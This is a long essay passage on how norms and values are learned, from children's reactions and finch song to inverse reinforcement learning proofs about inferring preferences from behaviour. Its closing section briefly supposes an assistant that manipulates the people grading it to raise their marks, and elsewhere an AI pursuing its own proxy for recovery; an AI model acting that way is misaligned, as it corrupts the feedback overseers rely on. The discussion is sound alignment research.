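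Each child saw the action in one of three ways. Some saw an adult who looked at them, said "Look!" and did it for their benefit. Others saw a stranger at a nearby table do the same action on purpose, without paying attention to them. The rest saw the stranger do it by accident and say "Oops!" In a second experiment, the objects were rubbish from a bin bag, such as a damaged snail shell, so that nothing about them suggested a proper use.

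The children protested against how the puppet performed the action, even when they had only glimpsed and overheard a stranger who was not teaching them. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023), in *Children’s Acquisition and Application of Norms*, summarise that the children attributed a norm unless the adult had marked the action as an accident. They call this tendency *promiscuous normativity* and suggest that it helps children learn a culture's many conventions quickly.

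The criteria for a protest were fairly generous. "You should not do it this way!" counted, but so did telling the adult that the puppet "does it differently", which need not mean that the puppet was doing it wrong. The experimenters also left out three children who had not corrected or helped the puppet in a warm-up game. Neither point explains why the children reacted differently to the accident, since the experimenters applied the same criteria and exclusion rule to all three groups.

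The children inferred a rule for everybody from one performance, which is far more than a bare record would justify. They were wrong, because the adult was not following any rule. This tendency would serve a child well among adults who mostly do things in the accepted way, but if such a child saw the two beginners castle out of check, the child would probably start telling other people to do it.

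The movement was the same in every group. The children took the adult's "Oops!" as a sign to disregard the performance, as Wittgenstein's observer disregards a slip of the tongue.

### Whether the capacity for norms is itself taught

Nobody had taught these children a rule about snail shells, but they had spent three years among people who taught them other things. Psychologists disagree about whether children are born ready to look for norms or learn to do so from the people around them.

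In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people have an innate mechanism for acquiring norms. It detects signs of a norm, works out what the norm requires and stores the result. A second mechanism motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. In their account, both mechanisms evolved specifically for norms, but the norms themselves vary between cultures, so children have to learn them. Sripada and Stich pointed out that every known society has norms, that norms matter greatly to survival and reproduction, that children grasp them early, and that people often comply when they have nothing to gain.

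In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that the capacity for norms is not shown to be innate by its importance, its presence across societies or its early development. Reading is also important, but it was invented too recently to have its own inherited mechanism. Societies that faced similar problems of cooperation could have developed norms independently. Early development would be good evidence only if children acquired the capacity before they had encountered enough information to learn it. She thinks they encounter a great deal, because adults reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions even when they are not trying to teach.

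Heyes proposes that two kinds of process produce normative behaviour. The first kind is inherited, works in many animals and is not specific to norms. A Victorian child who got smiles for standing up when an adult came in would eventually do it automatically. People also tend to like what is familiar and feel uneasy when something unexpected happens. They are therefore friendlier to those who behave in the usual way, which rewards conformity without anyone having to think about a rule.

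On her view, children develop the ability to think that something is required or forbidden later, from what other people say about behaviour. She calls this ability a *cognitive gadget*, a way of thinking that people inherit through their culture. If she is right, teaching passes on the idea of a standard as well as particular standards.

Heyes cites evidence that people readily confuse what is common with what is right. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to a certain kind of music, the children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some said this was "not allowed". In another experiment, adults saw imaginary hunting tools called stagnars, in various lengths, and learned how good each was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar blended the lengths they had seen with what they had learned about quality. Heyes thinks a mechanism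 built for norms should not confuse the common with the right so regularly.

The three-year-olds in the snail-shell experiment are a problem for the simplest version of Heyes's account. If they had objected to the puppet only because its action was unfamiliar, they should have objected just as much after the accident, since the children in every group had seen the adult's movement once. They must have taken into account whether the adult acted on purpose. Heyes could reply that children learn this distinction in their first three years, when people treat spilling milk very differently from throwing it. She says she aims to give researchers an alternative to test against the nativist view, not to prove that her account is right.

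Both theories imply that Crusoe could not learn the norms of a society he has never met. They differ over whether he could think of his own performances as right or wrong. If the capacity to do so is innate, he might, though the signs that are supposed to activate it come from other people. On Heyes's account, he would learn from his failures as other animals do, but would have had no conversations from which to build the idea of a rule.

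### Finches descended from untutored birds

Raising a child alone to settle this would be unethical, but biologists have done something similar with birds. Young male zebra finches learn to sing by imitating adult males. Feher (2009), in *Evolution of song culture in the zebra finch*, describes raising finches in complete isolation, so that they never heard another bird. They sang, but their songs were unstructured and differed from normal songs in the sound and arrangement of their syllables.

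In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch* (*Nature*, 2009), Fehér, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when other birds learn from these untutored singers. They gave some young males an untutored adult as their only tutor, later used those pupils to tutor the next generation, and so on. They also let song develop over several generations in a colony descended from untutored birds. In both settings, the young birds imitated their tutors but changed certain features of the song. These changes accumulated, and within three or four generations the songs had come close to those of wild-type birds.

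Zebra finches copy their tutors' songs imperfectly. *Zebra Finch Song Phonology and Syntactical Structure across Populations and Continents* cites an aviary study in which 12 per cent of the elements in a song came from no identifiable tutor, and several laboratory studies in which the figure was about 50 per cent. These changes moved the songs towards the wild type, whereas random changes would have made them drift in all directions. This suggests that inherited tendencies guided the changes.

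No bird in these lines had ever heard normal song, so none could have remembered it or taught it. But a solitary finch could not produce it; that took several generations, each improving on what it heard. The isolated bird seems to have had the right tendencies but nothing suitable to apply them to.

The finches recovered the general character of their species' song, but a particular tradition is harder to bring back. The regent honeyeater is an Australian songbird, and *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes an attempt to teach zoo-bred males the song typical of the Blue Mountains. Only two males in the zoo population, both from the wild, still sang it. In the first year, none of the young birds learned it, including those that heard recordings and those that lived in a large group with a tutor. After the researchers changed how they kept the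 birds, more learned it, and by the end 32 of the zoo's males (42 per cent) sang songs statistically indistinguishable from the traditional one.

If those two males had died first and left no recordings, later generations of zoo birds might still have developed a song with the general features of the species, but very likely not the Blue Mountains version. The old woman's village is in the same position. Its children will probably always have ceremonies of some kind, but if all trace of this one disappears, no inherited tendency will lead them to recreate the seventh step.

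### What a chain of learners ends up with

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007), the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish modelled a chain of learners in which each learner's performances become the next learner's examples. Like Tenenbaum's learners, theirs use examples to revise prior probabilities. Each learner then adopts a rule at random according to the revised probabilities, which statisticians call *sampling from the posterior*. A learner who thinks rule A is 95 per cent likely adopts it 95 per cent of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner follows a given rule approaches that rule's prior probability, whatever rule the first performer followed.

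Suppose there are two ways to light the lamp. Rule A is to light it from the hearth, and rule B is to light it from a candle. Every learner finds A more natural and gives it a prior probability of 0.7. She sees her teacher light the lamp once, and the teacher slips 10 per cent of the time by doing it the other way. If she sees the hearth, the probability that her teacher follows A is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.955.

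If she sees the candle, it is

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.206.

A teacher who follows A uses the hearth nine times out of ten, so A survives into the next generation with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206, or about 0.88. A teacher who follows B uses the hearth only one time in ten, so B gives way to A with probability 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206, or about 0.28. Repeating the calculation shows how the ceremony changes:

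| Generation | Chance of A if the founder followed A | Chance of A if the founder followed B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The long-run share p has to stay the same from one generation to the next, so p = 0.88p + 0.28(1 − p), which gives 0.70. After ten generations, a visitor who watched people light the lamp could learn what the villagers find natural, but almost nothing about the founder.

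More examples slow this change but don't alter the long-run probability of A. If each learner saw her teacher light the lamp three times, A would replace B with a probability of only about 0.08 in each generation. Ten generations after a founder who followed B, the chance of A would be about 0.49 instead of 0.70, but it would still be rising towards 0.70.

The result depends on how learners choose. If each learner always adopted the more probable rule instead of sampling, she would copy what she saw, and in the long run each rule would prevail half the time. But with a prior of 0.95 for A, she would choose A even after seeing the candle, and B would disappear in one generation. Strong biases can therefore influence a practice more than one would expect from the prior probabilities alone.

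Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the idea on people in another 2007 paper, *Iterated Learning*. Participants learned from examples how one quantity varied with another, and their answers became the examples for the next participant. These chains of participants usually ended with the two quantities rising together in a straight line, whatever relationship they started with. The finches' songs changed in a similar way, although nobody knows whether finches sample from anything like a posterior.

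The founder's rule disappears from these chains because each learner sees only the previous learner's performances. In a craft, learners would also see the results of their work. If a village's bias led it to open the oven door too early, its soufflés would be flat in every generation, and somebody might eventually work out why. A ceremony has no comparable result to reveal a mistake, but its participants can write down how to perform it. If each generation went back to the founder's own description, its misreadings would not become the next generation's examples.

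## Why observed behaviour alone does not reveal human values

The villagers could protect their ceremony by writing it down, but nobody has written down everything people value. This became a practical problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. For chess, programmers can set the reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is much less clear what reward would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

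*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the method to computer science, though economists had been doing something similar for years. In one economic study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers used Danish car owners' choices under very high taxes to estimate their preferences, and then predicted how they would respond to lower taxes, for which there was little precedent. In computer science, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

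Inferring a person's values from her behaviour is like inferring a standard of correct performance from a record of practice. If she wants to take her medicine but forgets, her behaviour departs from her values. An observer has to work out both what she values and when she has slipped from the same behaviour. Her values would be difficult to infer even if she never slipped.

### A perfectly rational swimmer

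Suppose a perfectly rational woman swims every day. An observer can infer that she values swimming at least as much as resting, but that leaves many possibilities. She may not care about anything, in which case swimming is as good as whatever else she might do. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

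Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all her rewards, or adding 10 to each, would not change what she prefers. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind *representational* and set it aside. A more important ambiguity is why she swims. She might enjoy it, or she might find it dull and do it to stay fit. Her behaviour depends on the total of immediate and later rewards, so it is consistent with either explanation.

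Rawat and Rust count how much the observer would have to infer. They describe behaviour by a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. If the woman can be fit or unfit, and can swim or rest, her policy has 2 free parameters: how likely she is to swim when fit, and how likely when unfit. Behind it are her rewards, her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and her *discount factor*, the weight she gives to tomorrow compared with today. For |S| states and |A| actions, Rawat and Rust put the number of parameters in this structure at

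1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| = 1 + 2 + 8 = 11.

The 1 is the discount factor, the 8 is the number of beliefs, and the 2 is the number of rewards still unknown if the observer already knows the reward for one action in each state, such as resting. Only four of the eight beliefs are free, because the probabilities of being fit and unfit tomorrow must add up to 1. But the observer would still have to infer seven numbers from two.

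Cao and colleagues show that an observer who knows the woman's discount factor and beliefs, but none of her rewards, still can't determine those rewards from her behaviour. There are four rewards to infer, one for each action in each state, and the policy provides only two numbers, so two remain free. In their model, the observer can choose any long-run values for being fit and being unfit, and exactly one reward function will have those values and produce the behaviour she saw.

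### What a second environment adds

The observer can learn more if the woman's circumstances change, provided that she is not perfectly consistent. Suppose that she swims on four days out of five, whether or not she is fit. Swimming makes her fit the next day and resting makes her unfit. Cao and colleagues assume an agent who chooses by the *softmax* rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain. In suitable units, the rule says that

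ln(probability of swimming ÷ probability of resting) = e + 0.9x,

where e is how much more she enjoys a swim than a rest, x is how much more a fit day is worth to her than an unfit one, and 0.9 is her discount factor. Since she is four times as likely to swim as to rest, e + 0.9x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Any e and x that satisfy this equation explain her behaviour equally well.

Now suppose a doctor gives her an injection that keeps her fit whatever she does. Fitness no longer gives her a reason to swim, so the right-hand side of the equation becomes e alone:

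| Explanation | e | x | Days she swims before the injection | Days she swims after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys swimming | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| She only wants to be fit | 0 | 1.54 | 80% | 50% |
| She dislikes swimming but badly wants to be fit | −1 | 2.65 | 80% | 27% |

The observer can work out e from her behaviour after the injection, and then x from what she did before it. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if a softmax agent has the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, its policies in both determine all of its rewards up to a constant. Two different discount factors would also work. A second pool where swimming had the same effect on fitness would not be different enough, because it would only give the observer the same equation again.

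Without the second environment, the observer could be badly wrong about what the woman will do after the injection. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for any reward function, there is another that the observer can't distinguish from it in the original environment, but that gives any values we choose to the actions whose effects have changed.

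Some values would remain hidden even if the observer saw behaviour in more environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) shows that the method can fail when part of the situation is outside the agent's control. If the woman prefers sunny days to rainy ones but nothing she does affects the weather, the observer may never learn of that preference.

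The two-environment result also needs strong assumptions. The injection must not change how much the woman enjoys swimming. The observer must know what the woman's actions lead to in each environment, how much weight she gives to the future, how random her choices are, and that she follows the softmax rule. The observer infers the strength of her preference from how often she rests, so if she were a perfect maximiser who swam every day, the observer would learn only that swimming was at least as good as resting.

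The softmax rule is therefore partly an assumption about slips, since it implies that the worse an error would be for her, the less likely she is to make it. But under this rule, her day of rest need not count as an error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually derive the same formula from influences the observer can't see. On that reading, the woman may have had a sore shoulder, so resting was best for her that day. Other researchers treat the randomness as a mistake, or as something the agent prefers for its own sake. All of them could fit the same equation to her behaviour and still disagree about whether she ever slips.

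In a single environment, the observer can't test the rule by seeing whether it fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward for each action can always be set to the logarithm of its probability. For the swimmer, this makes the reward for swimming higher than the alternative by ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, or 1.39, which matches the explanation that she simply enjoys swimming. If a gambler hated gambling but couldn't stop, the same method would give him a reward function on which he loved it.

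### A diner who takes cake and refuses salad

People make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. They procrastinate, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, often in the same way each time. An observer who doesn't know how rational a person is has to infer both the person's reward function and their *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

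Suppose a diner always takes cake when a waiter offers it, and always refuses salad. One can explain this with a *greedy* planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and rewards that match what she does. But an *anti-greedy* planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, would make her do the same things if the rewards were reversed. So would an *indifferent* planner, which makes her take cake and refuse salad whatever the rewards are:

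| Planner | Taking cake | Refusing cake | Taking salad | Refusing salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first explanation, the diner always gets what she wants. Under the second, she chooses wrongly every time, and under the third she doesn't want anything. A waiter who wants to please her would have to know which explanation is right, because he should bring her cake under the first and salad under the second, while under the third it doesn't matter what he brings.

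Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They call the proof trivial, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. The diner's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Their more realistic example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens, and she calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be convinced by his confident manner that he has them. The two motives give exactly opposite rewards in this hand, but both lead her to call.

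Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that we could usually find out what Alice wanted by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew Bob's cards. If she then folded a losing hand, we would say she wanted the money. But we would be assuming she was trying to get what she wanted and roughly knew how.

### Why watching the diner for longer does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. The observer can therefore already predict everything the diner will do, and would learn nothing more by watching. If the waiter brought soup and the diner accepted it, the greedy explanation would assign taking soup a reward of 1, and the anti-greedy explanation would assign it −1.

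Observing behaviour in a second environment does not solve the problem either. It helped with the swimmer because the observer already knew how her rewards led to her choices. A swimmer whose planner and rewards were both reversed would behave exactly as she did, both before and after the injection.

The observer cannot settle the matter by asking the diner either, because her answer is also behaviour. An anti-greedy planner would make her say that she loves cake if saying it had a low enough reward. If she winces after the first bite and pushes the plate away, she might be correcting a mistake, but her reaction also fits an explanation on which she always does what she most wants. Similarly, the stranger could dismiss the rule that a piece must *not* move diagonally only by assuming that people usually manage to follow their own rules.

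Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly someone might do if they tried to serve a person's values without knowing them. They measure this by *regret*, the difference between the best total reward possible and the total the person got. They cite a 2017 proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible.

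Comparing a reward function R with its reverse, −R, shows why. Suppose the helper's policy earns a total of V under R, where the best possible total is B and the worst is W. Its regret under R is B − V. Under −R, the best total is −W and the policy earns −V, so its regret is V − W. Adding the two gives

(B − V) + (V − W) = B − W,

which is the worst regret anyone could have under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of this or more. If the waiter tosses a coin to decide between cake and salad, he will be wrong half the time whichever the diner prefers, and no other method guarantees him a better result.

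This applies to a helper who can't rule out any reward function. Real waiters may still be good at inferring what people want, because they assume that people who keep taking cake probably like it.

### Whether simpler explanations are more likely to be true

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not justify the waiter's assumption. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function together as the length of the shortest program that generates both.

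A short extra instruction, to apply the planner to the rewards, is enough to turn the simplest such program that fits the diner's behaviour into her policy. Her policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest explanation of it. A short instruction is also enough to turn her policy into any of the three explanations in the table. For the greedy one, the instruction is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. All three must therefore be nearly as simple as the simplest explanation.

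They also show that an explanation and its reverse are about equally complex. Suppose the diner values her health and eats cake out of weakness. Adding one short instruction to that explanation reverses both her values and the way she pursues them.

A preference for simplicity can be useful in science even if it fails to reveal human values. A theory in physics can also be altered in two ways that cancel out, and the altered theory may be only slightly longer. But both theories give the same predictions, so a physicist who wants to predict an experiment can use either. A waiter who wants to please the diner has to choose between the two explanations of her behaviour, because they call for different dishes. The small difference in length doesn't clearly favour the right explanation, since "pick the highest" is no shorter than "pick the lowest".

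These results are proofs, but they depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could invent a language in which the program for the diner's true values and planner was just "0" and every rival was extremely long. A preference for short programs would then find the truth immediately. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which instructions like "reverse both" are short, but note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. As with *blant* and *strant*, a learner's language can make the right answer look simple, but only if someone chooses the language with that answer in mind.

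Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the three in the table. They offer this only as a conjecture, partly because they have no formal definition of a reasonable explanation. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's values would have to include how much of each price was due to bias, and the same for every other decision they make. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and one person's answers may change with the order of the questions. Finally, nobody has found a simple method of working out values from behaviour, though people have been trying for thousands of years.

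This part of the case is weaker. It gives good reason to think that the true explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If people's values and habits of thought produce their behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might use them, so the true explanation could be about as simple as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that the true explanation must still separate biases from preferences, and that no simple operation on the behaviour seems to do that. Neither side has proved its point. But even if the conjecture is false, the diner's true values and their reverse will still be about equally simple.

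Requiring programs to be fast as well as short doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent explanation still does well, and that the other two also do well if the planner can read the program that generates the rewards. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others value and how rational they are, since people judge each other's preferences and often agree.

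### Predicting an agent in new conditions

An observer who only wanted to predict the diner's behaviour, and who knew her entire policy, wouldn't need to know which explanation was right, because all three agree on everything she would do. But in practice nobody knows an agent's entire policy, and an observer who has seen an agent in one set of conditions may have to predict its behaviour in another.

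Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that this can be impossible even when the observer knows what the agent values and that it is rational. They assume that an AI system always chooses the action it expects to score best on a measure the observer can see. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the conditions where the observer has watched it. The observer doesn't know which causal model of the world these beliefs come from.

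Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The disease is related to blood pressure, and both may depend on things nobody has measured, such as the patient's general fitness. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that artificially improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that agree completely about the original patients but disagree about the new ones. Working through their figures gives these chances of a good outcome:

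| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI will choose B for the new patients if it relies on the first model and A if it relies on the second. Its record with the original patients, however long, fits both models.

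The record narrows the possibilities, but not enough to exclude either treatment. An observer could work out that the AI must expect B to do between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better than A for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out an action in a case like this. She is more likely to be able to if the new situation was already common in the old conditions, as it would be if most of the original patients had good blood pressure anyway. Watching a grounded AI under several conditions can narrow the range further. But if the AI knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out anything.

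They also consider whether an observer could tell if the AI regards its decisions as fair. They count a decision as fair if the AI believes that the same patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as a different race or sex. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing this. Its beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to infer, because its record limits how often it could think that a patient would have done better with the other treatment.

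The same methods apply to an AI whose beliefs are only approximately correct, though the limits are generally wider. The AI might also pursue something related to the outcome doctors measure but not identical to it, such as its own idea of what counts as recovery. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who knows how closely the two are connected can still narrow down what the AI will do. If she knows nothing about the connection, she can't rule out either treatment.

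## What could be added to behaviour so that values can be inferred

A waiter who assumes that people like the cake they keep taking is making a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't supply such an assumption. Researchers have suggested several ways to give a machine these assumptions, or to change its task so that it needs fewer of them.

### Whether Kasparov was trying to lose

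Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped introduce inverse reinforcement learning, questioned whether the impossibility result mattered in practice. Armstrong describes their exchange in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*. Russell's example was a game that the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov's moves are consistent with trying to lose and failing, but it would be ridiculous to believe that he was trying to lose.

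Armstrong agreed that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose. But Armstrong had sometimes tried to lose at chess to his young daughter, to encourage her, without making it too obvious. Occasionally he won anyway because she didn't see the trick he had left for her. We interpret Kasparov differently because he was the world champion and was playing in public for $700,000. If he played his own small daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, we would expect him to hold back. An observer could not learn that people want real dollars much more than Monopoly dollars by examining the notes.

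Russell is right that the correct assumption can be too obvious to need stating. But Armstrong's games with his daughter show that a programmer could not just tell a machine that chess players try to win, because the machine would also need to know a great deal about when they do.

Armstrong thinks people share most of this knowledge. They largely agree about when somebody is angry, for example, and that being drunk impairs judgement. He suggests that language models have absorbed these assumptions from what people write, so a machine could get them from a language model. To test this, he told GPT-3, an early language model, that Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000 and had moved his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. Asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win, the model answered that he definitely did. Armstrong then changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov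 was trying to encourage, and the model answered that Kasparov probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning.

The queen made the same move in both stories, so GPT-3 must have used the context. But the second story nearly gave the answer away by mentioning that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter. Someone watching through a window would have had to work that out. Armstrong tried only a few such prompts. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3, but doing better on the same stories would not show that they could interpret behaviour nobody had described for them.

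*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) sets a harder task, in which a language model has to learn a person's preferences from her choices and then recommend what she should choose in new situations. But the paper assumes, as standard economics does, that choices reveal preferences, so a model could do well on this task without being able to tell when someone had chosen badly.

One reader repeated Armstrong's prompts and got similar answers from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, but the original version gave a huge range of unhelpful answers. The sensible answers, and the assumptions behind them, may therefore have depended partly on whom OpenAI chose to give feedback and what it asked them to reward.

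Armstrong concludes that language models overcome the problem of inferring goals from behaviour, with the caveat that a model could write sensibly about "human flourishing" without meaning what we mean by it, especially in situations unlike any that people have written about. I am more cautious, because written judgements about people's motives are themselves human behaviour, and using them to infer values requires assuming that they are mostly right. If everyone who wrote about diners believed that people take cake out of greed, when they actually take it out of politeness, a machine that relied on those judgements would probably make the same mistake.

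Another reader suggested adding facts about the agent's origin. Natural selection produced humans, so their goals should have some connection with survival and reproduction, and their ways of making decisions should work reasonably well in the environment where they evolved. This proposal resembles Millikan's account of purposes and has the same weakness. Evolutionary history makes it unlikely that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, but a person may care about a sunrise for reasons unrelated to why her ancestors survived.

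### Learning from people whose goals are known

A machine could also learn from people whose goals somebody has already identified. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes treating an action as an *indication* of a goal, whether or not the action is a good way to achieve that goal. This allows the machine to learn from gestures, which inverse reinforcement learning handles badly. For example, a diner might pat his stomach and shake his head to refuse a cake. The gesture doesn't remove the cake, but a waiter who has seen many diners do this, and knows what they wanted, will take the plate away.

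The method is ordinary *supervised learning*, in which a machine learns from many examples paired with the right answers. The paper proves that with enough examples, and under standard assumptions, the machine's inferences become as good as the behaviour allows. Nobody has to describe how people make mistakes. But people must behave the same way when they use the system as they did in training. A waiter trained in one country, for example, might misread a nod in another. More importantly, somebody has to supply the right answers. If the researchers ask the diners what they wanted, they assume that the diners know and are telling the truth.

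### A person who is still finding out what she likes

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people already act roughly as well as they can. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume instead that the person is improving. In their example, a user of a film service tries several genres before deciding that she likes thrillers best. She finds out how much she enjoys each film, but the service records only what she chooses.

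One of their two models describes her as a *no-regret learner*. If R(a) is her reward for option a, the assumption is that after T choices her regret, measured against choosing her favourite every time, satisfies

T × R(her favourite) − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)] ≤ f(T),

where f(T) grows more slowly than T. She may go on making mistakes, but her average regret per choice must fall towards zero.

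The service can then use a very simple method, which is to guess that her favourite is whatever she chose last time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her regret is at most f(t) after every choice t, the total regret from following these guesses is at most 1 + f(T). Suppose she gets 1 from a thriller, 0.6 from a comedy and 0 from a western, and the service starts with the worst possible guess:

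| Night | She watches | Her regret | The service guesses | Its regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western | 1 | Western | 1 |
| 2 | Comedy | 0.4 | Western | 1 |
| 3 | Thriller | 0 | Comedy | 0.4 |
| 4 | Comedy | 0.4 | Thriller | 0 |
| 5 | Thriller | 0 | Comedy | 0.4 |
| 6 | Thriller | 0 | Thriller | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.8** | | **2.8** |

The service copies her choice from the night before, so it repeats her mistakes and adds at most one of its own. If she chooses in several situations, such as alone and with her children, the service can store her last choice in each. The guarantee then becomes f(T) plus the number of situations.

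This assumption rules out the explanation that the diner always picks what she likes least, because her regret would then keep growing. But it identifies little beyond a favourite. If the woman watches a thriller every night from the first, she may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may enjoy all films equally. She has no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that, for any method the service uses to estimate how much she likes each option, there is a no-regret learner for whom the method's total error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

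Their second model allows the service to learn more. The woman follows the softmax rule, like the swimmer, but bases her choices on her current *estimate* of how much she will enjoy each option. If R̂ₜ is her estimate at choice t, the assumption is that

‖R̂₁ − R‖ + ‖R̂₂ − R‖ + … + ‖R̂_T − R‖ ≤ f(T),

where ‖ ‖ means the largest error for any option, and f(T) grows no faster than some power of T below 1. The average error in her estimates must therefore disappear over time.

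The service now counts how often she chooses each option and takes logarithms. If 60 per cent of her films are thrillers, 30 per cent comedies and 10 per cent westerns, it infers that she prefers thrillers to comedies by ln(60/30), or 0.69, and comedies to westerns by ln(30/10), or 1.10, in suitable units. To get a reward for each option, it also has to fix their sum, because adding a constant to all the rewards would not change her choices.

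Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the total of the service's errors from the time she has tried every option is at most

(2/β) Σ (1/κₜ) √[2 ln(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)] + Σ (1/κₜ) f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

Here |A| is the number of options, and β measures how strongly she favours better ones. κₜ is the smallest share of any option, either in her choices so far or in the choices she would make if she knew her tastes perfectly. The first sum comes from seeing only a limited number of her choices, and the second from her early mistakes. If f(t) grows like √t and no option becomes extremely rare, the total grows only slightly faster than √T, so the service's average error falls towards zero. But if she would choose westerns only once in a thousand films, 1/κₜ is at least 1,000, and the guarantee will be of little use for a long time.

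The service also has to know β, and she has to be learning what she values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that even their second model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since it requires her estimates to become accurate eventually. Using this method, the service would infer that a gambler who becomes more consistent every year is discovering how much he loves gambling. The observer therefore has to assume that people are changing for the better, not just that they are changing in a settled direction.

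### Feedback that the learner can reinterpret

If people can be wrong about what they value, they can also be wrong when they tell a machine how it is doing. The AI researcher Abram Demski therefore proposed in 2020 that machines should *learn normativity*, by which he means correct behaviour in the sense of "should". His main example is learning a language. Texts contain errors. Nobody can state all the rules, and the rules people can state have exceptions. Even native speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. Texts, stated rules and native speakers' judgements are all good evidence of correct English, but any of them may be wrong in a particular case.

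Demski concludes that a machine should treat no feedback as certain and should be able to reinterpret earlier feedback. Suppose someone praises every answer an assistant gives before lunch and criticises every answer it gives afterwards. The assistant may at first infer that its afternoon answers are worse. Later it may learn that the person gets tired, and it should then reinterpret both the praise and the criticism. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski argues that people's feedback can be systematically biased, so allowing for random errors would not be enough.

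The assistant's method of interpreting feedback may also be wrong, and so may its method of improving that method. Demski wants people to be able to correct the assistant at every level, and wants what it learns at one level to help at the others. He also wants people to be able to criticise how it reaches an answer. An assistant might assume, for instance, that people value whatever they mark highly. This would predict their marks very well, but it would also give the assistant a reason to manipulate them. People would need to reject the assumption itself, even if all the answers so far had been good.

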